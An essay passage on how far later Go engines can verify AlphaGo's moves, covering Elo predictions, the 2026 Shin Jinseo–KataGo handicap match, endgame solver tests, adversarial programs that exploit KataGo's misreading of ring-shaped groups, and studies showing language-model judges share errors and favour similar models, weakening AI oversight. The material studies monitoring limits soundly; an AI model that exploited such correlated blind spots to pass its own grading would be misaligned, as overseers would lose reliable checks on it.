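where $N(a)$ is the number of visits the search gave the move, the sum runs over all the candidates, and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a move with a quarter of the visits gets played a quarter of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always plays the most-visited move.

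As an invented example, suppose two moves each have a policy prior of 30 per cent and share 10,000 visits, but one has a win rate half a percentage point lower. Under Wu's search formula, the weaker move receives about 2,300 visits. The program would play it 23 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 8 per cent at 0.5. If the move were five percentage points worse, it would receive only about 320 visits and be played 3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.1 per cent at 0.5. Choosing moves randomly in this way therefore produces many tiny deviations from the preferred move and very few large ones, much like Master's losses in the table.

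DeepMind added such randomness to AlphaGo Zero's training games, using a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves, so that the program would see a variety of positions. A contributor to the forum thread *Opening study with KataGo* describes a similar method, in which a programmer randomises a program's first 20 moves or so. Otherwise an opponent who played the program repeatedly might keep getting the same game.

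DeepMind has not published Master's settings for the online games, so this remains a guess. Uberdude also wondered whether Aja Huang, who worked on AlphaGo, saw a list of good moves and sometimes picked one that was not at the top. Another possible explanation is search length. Master played online at a fast pace, while the tool's figures come from ten million simulations per position, so the longer search may have ranked the moves differently. The half-point would then be a small correction, whereas under the random-choice explanation Master had already rated the other move higher but played a lower-rated one.

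In either case, the tool can't serve as an independent check on Master, because its win rates come from the same program. It also shows few alternatives once the opening is under way, often just the game move and one other, and it stops at around move 30, so it doesn't cover the middlegame.

### The Ke Jie games and AlphaGo Zero

The three games against Ke Jie in May 2017 have no published move-by-move engine review with figures. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that, according to AlphaGo's evaluation, Ke was playing perfectly. Ke later fell behind at the bottom of the board and resigned after move 155.

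Ke lost the first game by only half a point, but in a 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that, looking back, Ke had no chance. The narrow margin is consistent with that, because AlphaGo gave up points freely when its estimated chance of winning was high.

*SAI* (2019) reports an experiment that illustrates this habit. The developers designed SAI, a program for the small 9 by 9 board, to aim for larger margins. AlphaGo was unavailable, so they compared SAI with a strong Leela Zero network by having both play a much weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. So an engine that scores the Ke Jie games in points would probably find many small losses by AlphaGo in the later stages.

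AlphaGo Zero was strong enough to punish Master's mistakes, and DeepMind released some of the games it won against Master. AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017) quotes Redmond's impression of one of them. To him, Master seemed to evaluate the game as won and to be wrapping it up, as it had against human professionals, and he wondered whether it had misread a 60-move sequence. If so, the error was more serious than any in the teaching tool's figures. But Redmond only raised this as a question and gave no engine analysis.

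The table includes Master's 36th move against Tang Weixing, another celebrated move without a published re-evaluation.

| Move or idea | Verdict | Engine | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's play against Fan Hui, 2015 | Real errors | Unnamed modern engines | Not published |
| Game 1 against Lee, move 102 (R10) | None on the move; White was already comfortable | Unnamed modern engines | Not published |
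| Game 2, moves 151, 157 and 159 | No documented re-evaluation | None | Unknown |
| Game 5, move 40 (N8) | No documented re-evaluation | None | Unknown |
| Game 5, move 58 (T7) | Probably a real error | AlphaGo's own estimate only | Win rate barely changed |
| "Freedom", White 20 | Undecided in 2016 commentary; no later verdict | None | Unknown |
| "Freedom", White 126 | A loss of territory, according to Fan | None | Not published |
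| Early 3-3 invasion | Confirmed as playable | KataGo and other modern engines; AlphaGo Master | None; 0.1 percentage points ahead of an enclosure in one position |
| Leaving out the 3-3 exchanges | No figures from a later engine | None | Unknown |
| New Magic Sword line | No documented re-evaluation | None | Unknown |
| Six stones on the second line | No documented re-evaluation | None | Unknown |
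| Master's shoulder hit against Zhang, move 10 | Sound, with a tiny loss at most | AlphaGo Master | 0.5 percentage points |
| Master's move 36 against Tang Weixing | No documented re-evaluation | None | Unknown |
| AlphaGo's moves against Ke Jie | No documented re-evaluation | None | Unknown |

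## How far the later engines can be trusted as judges

Most engine verdicts on AlphaGo's moves were published without figures, so readers have to decide how far to trust the engine. The later engines are almost certainly stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, although none of them has played it. They still make mistakes, more often in some kinds of position than in others, and researchers have measured some of these mistakes against known answers.

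### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns results into ratings and ratings into predictions. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent, which DeepMind rounds to 75. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player wins ten games for every loss, and with 800 points, a hundred. Applied to the ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper, the formula gives these predictions:

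| Stronger version | Weaker version | Rating lead | Weaker version should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 595 | 1 game in 32 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | 1 game in 630 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 327 | 1 game in 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | 1,446 | 1 game in 4,100 |

DeepMind tested one of these predictions directly. The ratings imply that AlphaGo Zero should win 87 games in 100 against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89. The two figures are close even though the ratings come from games with five seconds per move and the match had two-hour time controls.

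The 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee is a less precise measure of the gap, because no finite lead predicts a perfect score. A player who wins 97 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, has about a 5 per cent chance of winning 100 games in a row. The match therefore supports a lead of at least 600 points. The test was otherwise fair. Silver and colleagues used the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the Seoul match conditions, and AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. The rating of 5,185 belongs to the larger, 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which did not play this match.

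Ratings are only comparable within one pool of players. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) gives a rating of about 13,489 for one of KataGo's networks. That figure comes from games among KataGo's own networks, on a scale with its own starting point, so it does not put the network 8,300 points above AlphaGo Zero.

### The gap in the chain

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so no later public engine has played the version that faced Lee. DeepMind's tournament included three outside programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, but they were older and much weaker. A chart from DeepMind (2017) gives Crazy Stone an Elo rating of about 1,900, which means it would beat AlphaGo Lee about once in 40,000 games. It would presumably do no better against KataGo, so a match between Crazy Stone and KataGo today could not show whether KataGo or AlphaGo Lee was stronger.

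The later engines' strength has to be compared with AlphaGo's through other opponents. The first version of Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat top-30 professionals 20–0, and *ELF OpenGo* describes a later version that was stronger still. KataGo surpassed ELF's final network in 2019. KataGo's main run ended with a network the same size as ELF's, so its lead did not come from a bigger network.

The step from AlphaGo Lee to ELF is the weak one, because it relies on results against human opponents. AlphaGo Lee won four games out of five against one professional, which is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from under 30 to over 99 per cent. ELF's 20–0 record is consistent with any rate above about 86 per cent, so on these scores alone the two programs could be equally strong.

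The design of the later programs is a second reason to think they are stronger. DeepMind tested two of the changes it made between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. Switching to a newer type of network, the residual network, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. KataGo has both features and years of further training, so it would be odd if it were weaker than AlphaGo Lee, even on a hobbyist's computer.

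Another reason to trust today's engines as judges is that they can give strong professionals a head start and still win. AlphaGo Lee never tried this in public, so there is no direct comparison. But it lost an even game to Lee Sedol, while a professional has practically no chance of beating a current engine without a head start.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first and won the other two.

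A two-stone handicap means Black places two stones before White's first move. White also received only half a point of komi. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that together these are worth about 18 points, or roughly one and a half turns, which agrees with the estimate that a pass on the empty board loses about 12 points.

KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. It had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours, plus one 30-second overtime period. These conditions were modest for the engine, since a reviewer with one such card can give a position about the same computation in 80 seconds.

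In the first game, KataGo's second stone, at move 3, was so unusual that Shin felt his preparation had become worthless. He played cautiously and his lead shrank. At move 90 he made a small error, which KataGo punished at once. He then had to try to kill a White group in the centre, failed, and resigned after losing a large group of his own.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026). It was the first official win by a professional against KataGo, even with a handicap. He chose a very large corner sequence to use up space early. He said that this plan worked, but that in the middle of the game he thought he was losing (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Morse pointed out that Shin had memorised the answers to that sequence from KataGo itself. The engine could not take this preparation into account.

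Shin won the calmer third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). He had started about 18.5 points ahead, so over his 110 moves he lost about seven more points through errors than KataGo did, or about 0.06 points per move. In the second game the figure was about 0.1.

KataGo's handicap mode was probably off or turned down, but the evidence is second-hand. In this mode, the engine plays as if its opponent searches less deeply, and chooses aggressive moves that a weaker player is likely to answer badly. Morse explained that the developers trained it with games between a copy with many playouts and a copy with few. The strange third move in game 1 made him think the mode was on, but he later said that some of these features had been "tuned down a little bit", and that the sponsors might turn handicap mode on for a rematch in 2027. The mode helps win handicap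 games, but a reviewer grading an old move should leave it off because it favours moves that a stronger player could refute.

Two stones seems to be roughly the right handicap between KataGo and the best human under these conditions, but three games are too few to settle it more exactly. If KataGo's real chance of winning each game were 75 per cent, Shin would still win at least two of the three about 16 per cent of the time. If it were 90 per cent, which is the share Morse gives for the Chinese engine Fine Art in casual two-stone games against professionals, he would do so about 3 per cent of the time. But those casual games allow a minute per move, and Shin had five hours. He had also said before the match that in practice he had never beaten an engine with two stones, only with three.

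Morse worked out that losing seven points in the whole game would have kept Shin close in an even game without komi, but he didn't really believe it. A player with a large lead can simplify the position and avoid fights, which isn't possible in an even game. The result shows that the best human player can keep his errors small by KataGo's standards over a long game, but not that Shin could compete with KataGo in an even game.

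The match also shows that a win rate does not account for a difference in strength between the players. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that Shin began the third game with a 99 per cent chance of winning. That figure assumed two players of KataGo's strength rather than a human against KataGo. Shin had lost the first game with the same two-stone start, and Fine Art wins about nine such games in ten.

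### Endgames with known answers

Matches show how often an engine wins, but measuring how often it picks the correct move requires knowing that move, which in Go is possible only for special positions. Asmaul Husna and Martin Müller of the University of Alberta used endgame puzzles for this, in which most of the board already belongs to one player and a few small areas are still open.

The researchers started with 22 problems from a mathematics book on Go by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a one-point mistake loses the game. A program called an exact solver finds the answer by dividing the board into independent areas, working out every line of play in each, and combining the results. Some solutions are more than 60 moves long. Because the solver needs clear borders between the areas, the researchers also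 used versions of the problems with the borders filled in.

They then had the solver play perfectly from nine of the modified problems and added the 126 positions that arose to the test set. Another 371 came from parts of one large problem, C.11. They tested a strong KataGo network and a very weak one, with and without search, and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows how often KataGo picked a correct move.

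| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| From parts of C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The last two groups are much easier because many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original and modified problems have only one or two.

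The study's headline figure of 90.8 per cent comes from a different test. KataGo, with the strong network and 500 visits per move, played matches against the solver from positions in the perfect games and kept the win in 90.8 per cent of them. One mistake was enough to lose a match, so the score for matches is lower than the score for single moves. For example, an engine that finds a winning move 98.3 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of finding six in a row. KataGo won every match that began from the parts of C.11.

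Searching longer did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In the original problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. KataGo suggested three different losing moves across its searches, and after 25,600 visits it was devoting almost all its search to one of them, F11. It gave every move, including K1, a win rate below 40 per cent, although the position was won.

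KataGo failed in a different way on the modified version of C.11. After about 1,600 visits it chose P9, a winning move, but with more visits it switched to C5, which loses. A longer search can therefore give a worse answer. KataGo's win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout.

These puzzles are artificial. They contain long corridors with nearly equal values, which Husna and Müller think KataGo has not learned to compare properly. An engine trained mostly on its own games may meet few positions like them, so the error rates can't be applied directly to AlphaGo's games. The errors also lose few points, though each one changes the winner.

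Another result in the study matters more for grading moves. In many of the positions, one move gains more than any other in its local area, and the researchers checked whether KataGo chose it. With the strong network and 100 visits, KataGo found a move that kept the best result in all 345 such positions from C.11, but it found the most valuable move in only 73.8 per cent. In the perfect games, the figures were 97.6 and 85 per cent. KataGo was better at finding a good enough move than at ranking good moves, and a reviewer needs that ranking to judge whether one of AlphaGo's moves was slightly worse than another.

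### Errors that last for many moves

An engine's errors can also persist from one position to the next. In one comparison, ELF OpenGo evaluated the same positions with 100,000 playouts and with 200,000. For long runs of moves, the longer search gave consistently higher or consistently lower estimates than the shorter one.

If the differences were independent, their direction would change about half the time, and a given ten in a row would all point the same way only once in 512 tries. Long runs therefore suggest that some feature of the position, such as the status of a group, affected the estimate until that feature was settled. Doubling the search changed how the engine evaluated the feature, and so changed the estimate for every position that contained it.

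An engine that misjudges a position can still grade a move correctly, because the grade is the difference between two estimates. Suppose the engine overrates Black by three points because it misjudges a White group. If it misjudges the group equally after both moves being compared, the three points cancel. But if one of the moves settles the group, the engine corrects its error, and the three points appear as a gain or loss for whoever played that move. A sudden jump in an evaluation graph can therefore come from the engine correcting an old misjudgment rather than from a new mistake by the player.

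### Large groups that KataGo wrongly thought were safe

KataGo has made far bigger errors than these. Some versions estimated their win rate at above 90 per cent in positions where they were about to lose a large group.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a separate program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It lets KataGo surround a small living group with a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Husna and Müller cite the results, in which such attackers won more than 99 per cent of their games against KataGo without search and more than 97 per cent against KataGo with some search.

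The attackers beat KataGo but are otherwise poor Go players, and human amateurs can beat them. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results.

KataGo's developers have only partly fixed this weakness. They added positions of this kind to its training, which made the original attack much less effective. But in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against an updated KataGo network, and these still won most of their games. Morse said in 2026 that members of an online computer Go community collect positions that KataGo misreads, usually very complicated ones about whether a group of stones can survive, so that the developers can train it on them.

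Ring-shaped groups of this kind are rare in normal play, and none appears in the diagrams of move 37 or move 78, so the weakness gives no direct reason to doubt either verdict. But it shows how long a serious error can go unnoticed. Wu's main run alone included 4.2 million games, and KataGo learned to play better than any human without learning to count the liberties of such a ring.

### Strength is an average

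A rating summarises whole games, in which each player makes a hundred or more decisions. So one engine can be much stronger than another and still be wrong in many of the positions where they disagree.

Suppose AlphaGo and a judge engine prefer different moves 30 times in a game, and the better move is worth one point more each time. If the judge is right 20 times and AlphaGo ten, the judge's choices are worth ten points more overall, which is enough to win nearly every game between engines of this strength. Yet if a reviewer picks one disagreement at random, there is still a one-in-three chance that AlphaGo was right.

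In the two games he won in the Shin match, Shin lost at most a tenth of a point per move relative to KataGo. Differences this small decide games when they add up, but in a single position they are hard to separate from random variation between searches.

The two KataGo networks in the Alberta study have ratings of about 13,489 and 7,098 in KataGo's own pool. Taken literally, that gap means the weak network would win one game in ten thousand trillion. But the difference in their accuracy on the original problems was fairly modest, because these problems happened to test something that neither network had learned well. Without search, the strong network found a correct move 58 per cent of the time and the weak one 40 per cent. With 102,400 visits, the weak network reached about 60 per cent.

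An engine that no one can beat may still make mistakes. Husna and Müller give the example of Awari, a board game that researchers have solved completely. Researchers compared the two best Awari programs, Marvin and Softwari, with the solution and found that they had played a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases. Until then, people had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

The moves people choose to check are also unrepresentative. Commentators noticed AlphaGo's celebrated moves because they were strange, and strange moves may lead to positions that are rare in an engine's training. A reviewer therefore can't infer an engine's accuracy on those moves from its average accuracy, even if that average is well measured.

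### Smooth positions and sharp ones

Wu trusts engines more in smooth positions, such as the one at move 37, than in sharp ones that depend on a long forcing sequence. This makes sense because in a smooth position, two candidate moves usually lead to similar boards, so most of the network's errors appear in both estimates and cancel. In a sharp position, one move may save a group and the other lose it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that saving the group is worth 40 points, and the engine gives it a 90 per cent chance of survival when it is in fact dead. The score lead is then wrong by 36 points, and the other move's estimate has no matching error to cancel this.

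The search can also be slow to correct an error, because a move's average value still includes the visits from before the engine found the right reply. If the first 10,000 visits average 80 per cent and the engine then finds a reply that puts the true value at 10 per cent, another 1,000 visits to that reply lower the average only to about 74 per cent, and 10,000 lower it to 45. With enough time the error disappears, unless a low policy prior keeps the engine from ever finding the reply.

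Morse came to a similar view from the Shin match. He thought Shin was the better reader in all three games, but that KataGo was better at choosing the best of several quite different results, each of which left Shin ahead by seven to nine points. This is one teacher's impression, but it fits the kind of errors that KataGo's users report.

The other half of Wu's claim, that engines are good at smooth positions, is harder to test. They may look more reliable there partly because nobody can identify their mistakes. The best evidence for this half is that they keep outplaying professionals in openings and quiet middlegames, where there is often little to calculate.

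KataGo's judgment that move 37 was good therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, and a large hidden error is unlikely. Its ranking of P10, G4, E12 and D12 deserves less trust, because the Alberta results suggest that KataGo is worse at ranking sound moves than at finding one.

Move 78 led to a sharp position, which engines can easily misjudge, as Leela Zero did in 2018. KataGo's evaluation that Black was still comfortable would therefore be less reliable on its own than its evaluation of move 37. The verdict on move 78 is more secure than the one on move 37 only because professionals had already worked out the reply at L10.

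The same distinction is useful for AlphaGo's other moves. A reviewer could accept an engine's evaluation of the early 3-3 invasion, or of Master's shoulder hits, as a reasonable estimate with an error of perhaps a point. For T7 in game 5, where the survival of a whole corner group was at stake, it would be better to get the engine's main line and read it out move by move.

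## Whether one engine can certify another's superhuman judgment

KataGo's published verdicts on move 37 are favourable, and its playing strength is a reason to believe them. But KataGo and AlphaGo are the same sort of program, and a sceptic can object that praise from one for the other settles very little. Say that an engine approves a move when it rates the move about level with its own first choice. The objection then runs:

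1. No human player can tell whether move 37 was good, because AlphaGo judges such positions better than any human.
2. KataGo approves move 37.
3. No human player can check KataGo's judgment either, for the same reason.
4. So anyone who accepts the approval is trusting one superhuman program because another program of the same kind agrees with it, and has no better grounds than before.

KataGo earned its standing by winning games. The rules of Go determine the result of a finished game, and a beginner can count the score without understanding any of the moves. KataGo's wins therefore don't depend on anyone trusting its win-rate estimates.

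This answers premise 3, at least partly. Although nobody can check KataGo's judgment of individual quiet moves, anyone can check how its games turn out. The argument is therefore not strictly circular, because KataGo's reputation doesn't depend on AlphaGo having been right about anything. KataGo learned from its own games, and it would beat professionals today even if AlphaGo had lost in Seoul.

A Go engine's training depends on an outside check, the results of finished games, which keep it tied to the rules of Go. The network learns to predict which moves its own search will choose, while the search relies on the network. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen wondered whether a network could keep improving this way without any new games. They thought this could work only as fine-tuning for an already strong network, because there would be no external reward to learn from.

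The reply does not establish that an engine that wins games is also right about a particular move. KataGo's strength is an average over whole games, and when it plays against itself, both sides share its misjudgments, so the results may never expose them. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen wrote in 2020 that everyone agreed the networks were still very far from perfect play. Developers stop training a network because computing costs money, so a finished network may still have more to learn.

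An engine's good record is still evidence about a single case, as a human expert's is. But a weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. The claim that P10 was as good as G4 has no such outcome to check it against, because the game in Seoul continued from only one of those moves.

Premise 1 is also too strong as a general claim about AlphaGo's games. Professionals worked out the answer to Lee's wedge at L10 without an engine, and a reader can follow their lines. The objection is strongest in quiet positions such as the one at move 37, but engines are supposed to be most reliable in those positions.

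### From self-approval to an independent check

The more KataGo differs from AlphaGo, the more its favorable evaluation of move 37 adds to the evidence that the move was good. AlphaGo chose the move, so its own win rate for it is no further evidence. An engine with a similar design and training can add some evidence, but a method that shares only the rules of the game with AlphaGo can add much more.

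| Source of approval | What it shares with AlphaGo Lee | What its approval could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee's own win rate | Everything | Nothing new |
| Leela Zero | Self-play, neural networks, tree search | Accidents of one training run; habits learned from human games |
| KataGo | The same, but it also learns from the score and from who owns each point | The same, and some errors that come from learning only who won |
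| An exact solver, or a line that people can read to the end | The rules of Go | Any error in a learned evaluation |

Leela Zero is close to AlphaGo on this scale. If several engines like it, each trained from a different random start, rate a move as good, that rating is probably not a fluke of one training run. But an error that comes from the method they share would appear in all of them. Leela Zero repeated AlphaGo's wrong reply to the wedge, which suggests that such errors exist.

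KataGo is somewhat less similar to AlphaGo because it was trained on score and ownership. It is still much closer to AlphaGo than to an exact solver, because its evaluation of a quiet opening position is also a learned estimate.

Separately trained engines might agree on move 37 because they share an error or because the move really was good. If it was good, strong engines of any design ought to rate it highly. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on how much more often they would agree on a good move than on a bad one.

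### How much a second engine adds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Someone who sees the evidence can update their odds on the claim by multiplying them by this ratio.

In a hypothetical example, two engines, A and B, grade the same 10,000 good moves and 10,000 bad moves. Each engine wrongly approves 5 per cent of the bad moves and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones.

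Engine A alone approves 9,500 of the good moves and 500 of the bad ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. If B's errors are independent of A's, B also approves 95 per cent of those 9,500 good moves, which is 9,025, and 5 per cent of the 500 bad ones, which is 25. The ratio for moves that both engines approve is therefore 361 to 1.

Now suppose that B repeats 80 per cent of A's errors. Both engines approve 400 of the bad moves. Each rejects 500 of the good moves, and 400 of these are the same moves, so at least one engine rejects 600 and both approve 9,400. B's approval therefore raises the ratio of good to bad moves only from 19 to 23.5 (9,400 to 400).

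For an error rate $e$ and a shared fraction $s$, the ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{1 - 2e + se}{se}$$

The next table uses the same invented 5 per cent error rate. The last two columns give the probability that the move is good after both engines approve it, for someone who initially gave it an even chance of being good and for someone who gave such a strange move only one chance in ten.

| Share of A's errors that B repeats | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
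|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 361 | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 61 | 98.4% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 37 | 97.4% | 80.4% |
| 80% | 23.5 | 95.9% | 72.3% |
| 100% (the same engine again) | 19 | 95.0% | 67.9% |

Whether the approvals are independent matters most to someone who seriously doubted the move. A professional who gave move 37 one chance in ten of being good in 2016 should be nearly certain it was good after two independent approvals. If the two approvals were closely related, the professional should still think there is more than one chance in four that it was bad.

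If B rejects a move that A approved, the rejection completely cancels A's approval. With 80 per cent of the errors shared, A approves and B rejects 100 of the bad moves and 100 of the good ones, a ratio of 1. The same happens if the errors are independent. A related engine is therefore weak evidence for a move when it agrees and strong evidence against it when it doesn't. Move 37 passed a test it could have failed, but a bad move that AlphaGo had wrongly approved would often have passed too.

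The 5 per cent error rate is too low if strange moves lead to positions that engines misjudge more often than usual. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the ratio is 4 for one engine, 16 for two independent engines, and 4.75 for two engines that share 80 per cent of their errors.

### Shared errors among language models

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors AlphaGo's successors share. Researchers have measured this for language models, because developers now use one model to grade another's answers.

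Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Raw agreement is a poor measure, since two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance. CAPA corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_\text{obs} - c_\text{exp}}{1 - c_\text{exp}}$$

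Here $c_\text{obs}$ is how often the two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to the possible answers, and $c_\text{exp}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The invented engines that share 80 per cent of their errors agree on 98 per cent of moves, against 90.5 per cent expected by chance, so their CAPA is 0.79.

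Goel and colleagues then had nine language models mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71 per cent and a Llama model 67, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41. Part of the pattern arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

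The study also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If the same held for Go engines, stronger judges would make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. This finding is only a correlation. To establish its cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

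*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger group. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. A model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A Go engine can likewise approve a bad move that both programs overrate, or mark down a good move that only the other program rates correctly.

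Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A correlation of 0.56 between the two invented Go engines would give a likelihood ratio of about 32.

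Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert $n$ correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine language models from seven families had an average error correlation $\rho$ of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from independent votes. Adding more models at the same average correlation cannot raise the number of equivalent independent votes above $1/\rho$. For engines as closely related as the invented pair, that limit is about 1.3, so a reviewer who added ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and five versions of KataGo would still have little more than one independent vote.

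The evidence is less clear on which differences make judges more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from one company and from several. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by testing how well a file-compression program could shrink pairs of responses together. Pairs of models whose responses had less structure in common also shared fewer failures on other tasks, though the association was modest. A judge's behavior may therefore be a better guide to its independence than who built it.

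Making a panel more independent can also make it less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, which doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The same trade-off would apply to reviewing Go moves, since a program with a completely different design would probably be much weaker than KataGo.

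None of these correlations carries over directly to Go. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, whereas Leela Zero and KataGo each generated their own games. The engines therefore lack one source of shared error, but they still share a method. Some of the language models' apparent shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key made little difference, but they didn't test a key that was wrong in the same direction as the models. In Kohli's main test, the key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and all nine models disagreed with it on 51 of 1,000 items. The models may have been right about some of those.

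### Engines as the standard in research

Researchers who study human play have faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Their Decision Quality Index for a move is 100 per cent minus the win rate it loses compared with KataGo's choice.

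The index changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. The researchers also identified the move in each game that first made the sequence differ from any in their records. Before strong engines appeared, that move scored 0.61 percentage points below other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09, so these new moves had improved more than the players' other moves.

KataGo would by definition score 100 on this index, because it is both the player and the standard. A human move better than KataGo's could lose marks if KataGo undervalued it. Professionals now study with KataGo and similar engines, so if KataGo overvalues some kind of position and they learn to do the same, their index goes up.

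Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely memorised engine moves. They left out the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice and still found the improvement. They also found it between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has left known sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line. These are good tests of memorisation, but they don't exclude a shared bias, because a player who had absorbed KataGo's general preferences, including the mistaken ones, would pass them all.

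Still, professionals have probably become stronger, since their play has moved closer to that of an engine that beats them all. The size of the improvement is less certain, because averaging over millions of moves removes random noise but leaves any consistent error in place.

Chess researchers argued about this a decade before AlphaGo. In 2006 Guid and Bratko ranked the world champions by comparing their moves in title matches with those preferred by the chess engine Crafty. They limited Crafty to a search of 12 plies (six moves by each side) and measured, in pawns, how much worse each champion's move was than Crafty's. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. Crafty's rating was about 2,620, lower than many of the champions' ratings.

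The computer scientist Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, replied that the method only showed which champion played most like Crafty. It would also rank Crafty first among chess engines, ahead of much stronger ones. He gave examples of good moves that Crafty underrated, including Garry Kasparov's bishop move to h6 against Nigel Short. The move was crushing and perhaps the only way to win, but Crafty rated it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not list it among its top 20.

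Guid and Bratko answered with a calculation. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability $p$, the engine finds it with probability $p_c$, and each position has $n$ inferior moves that are equally likely as mistakes. The player matches the engine's choice when both find the best move or both make the same mistake:

$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

In one example, three players find the best move 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and the engine judging them finds it only 70 per cent of the time. Each position has ten inferior moves. The engine scores the players at 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent. These scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player whose strength matches the engine's gets no advantage.

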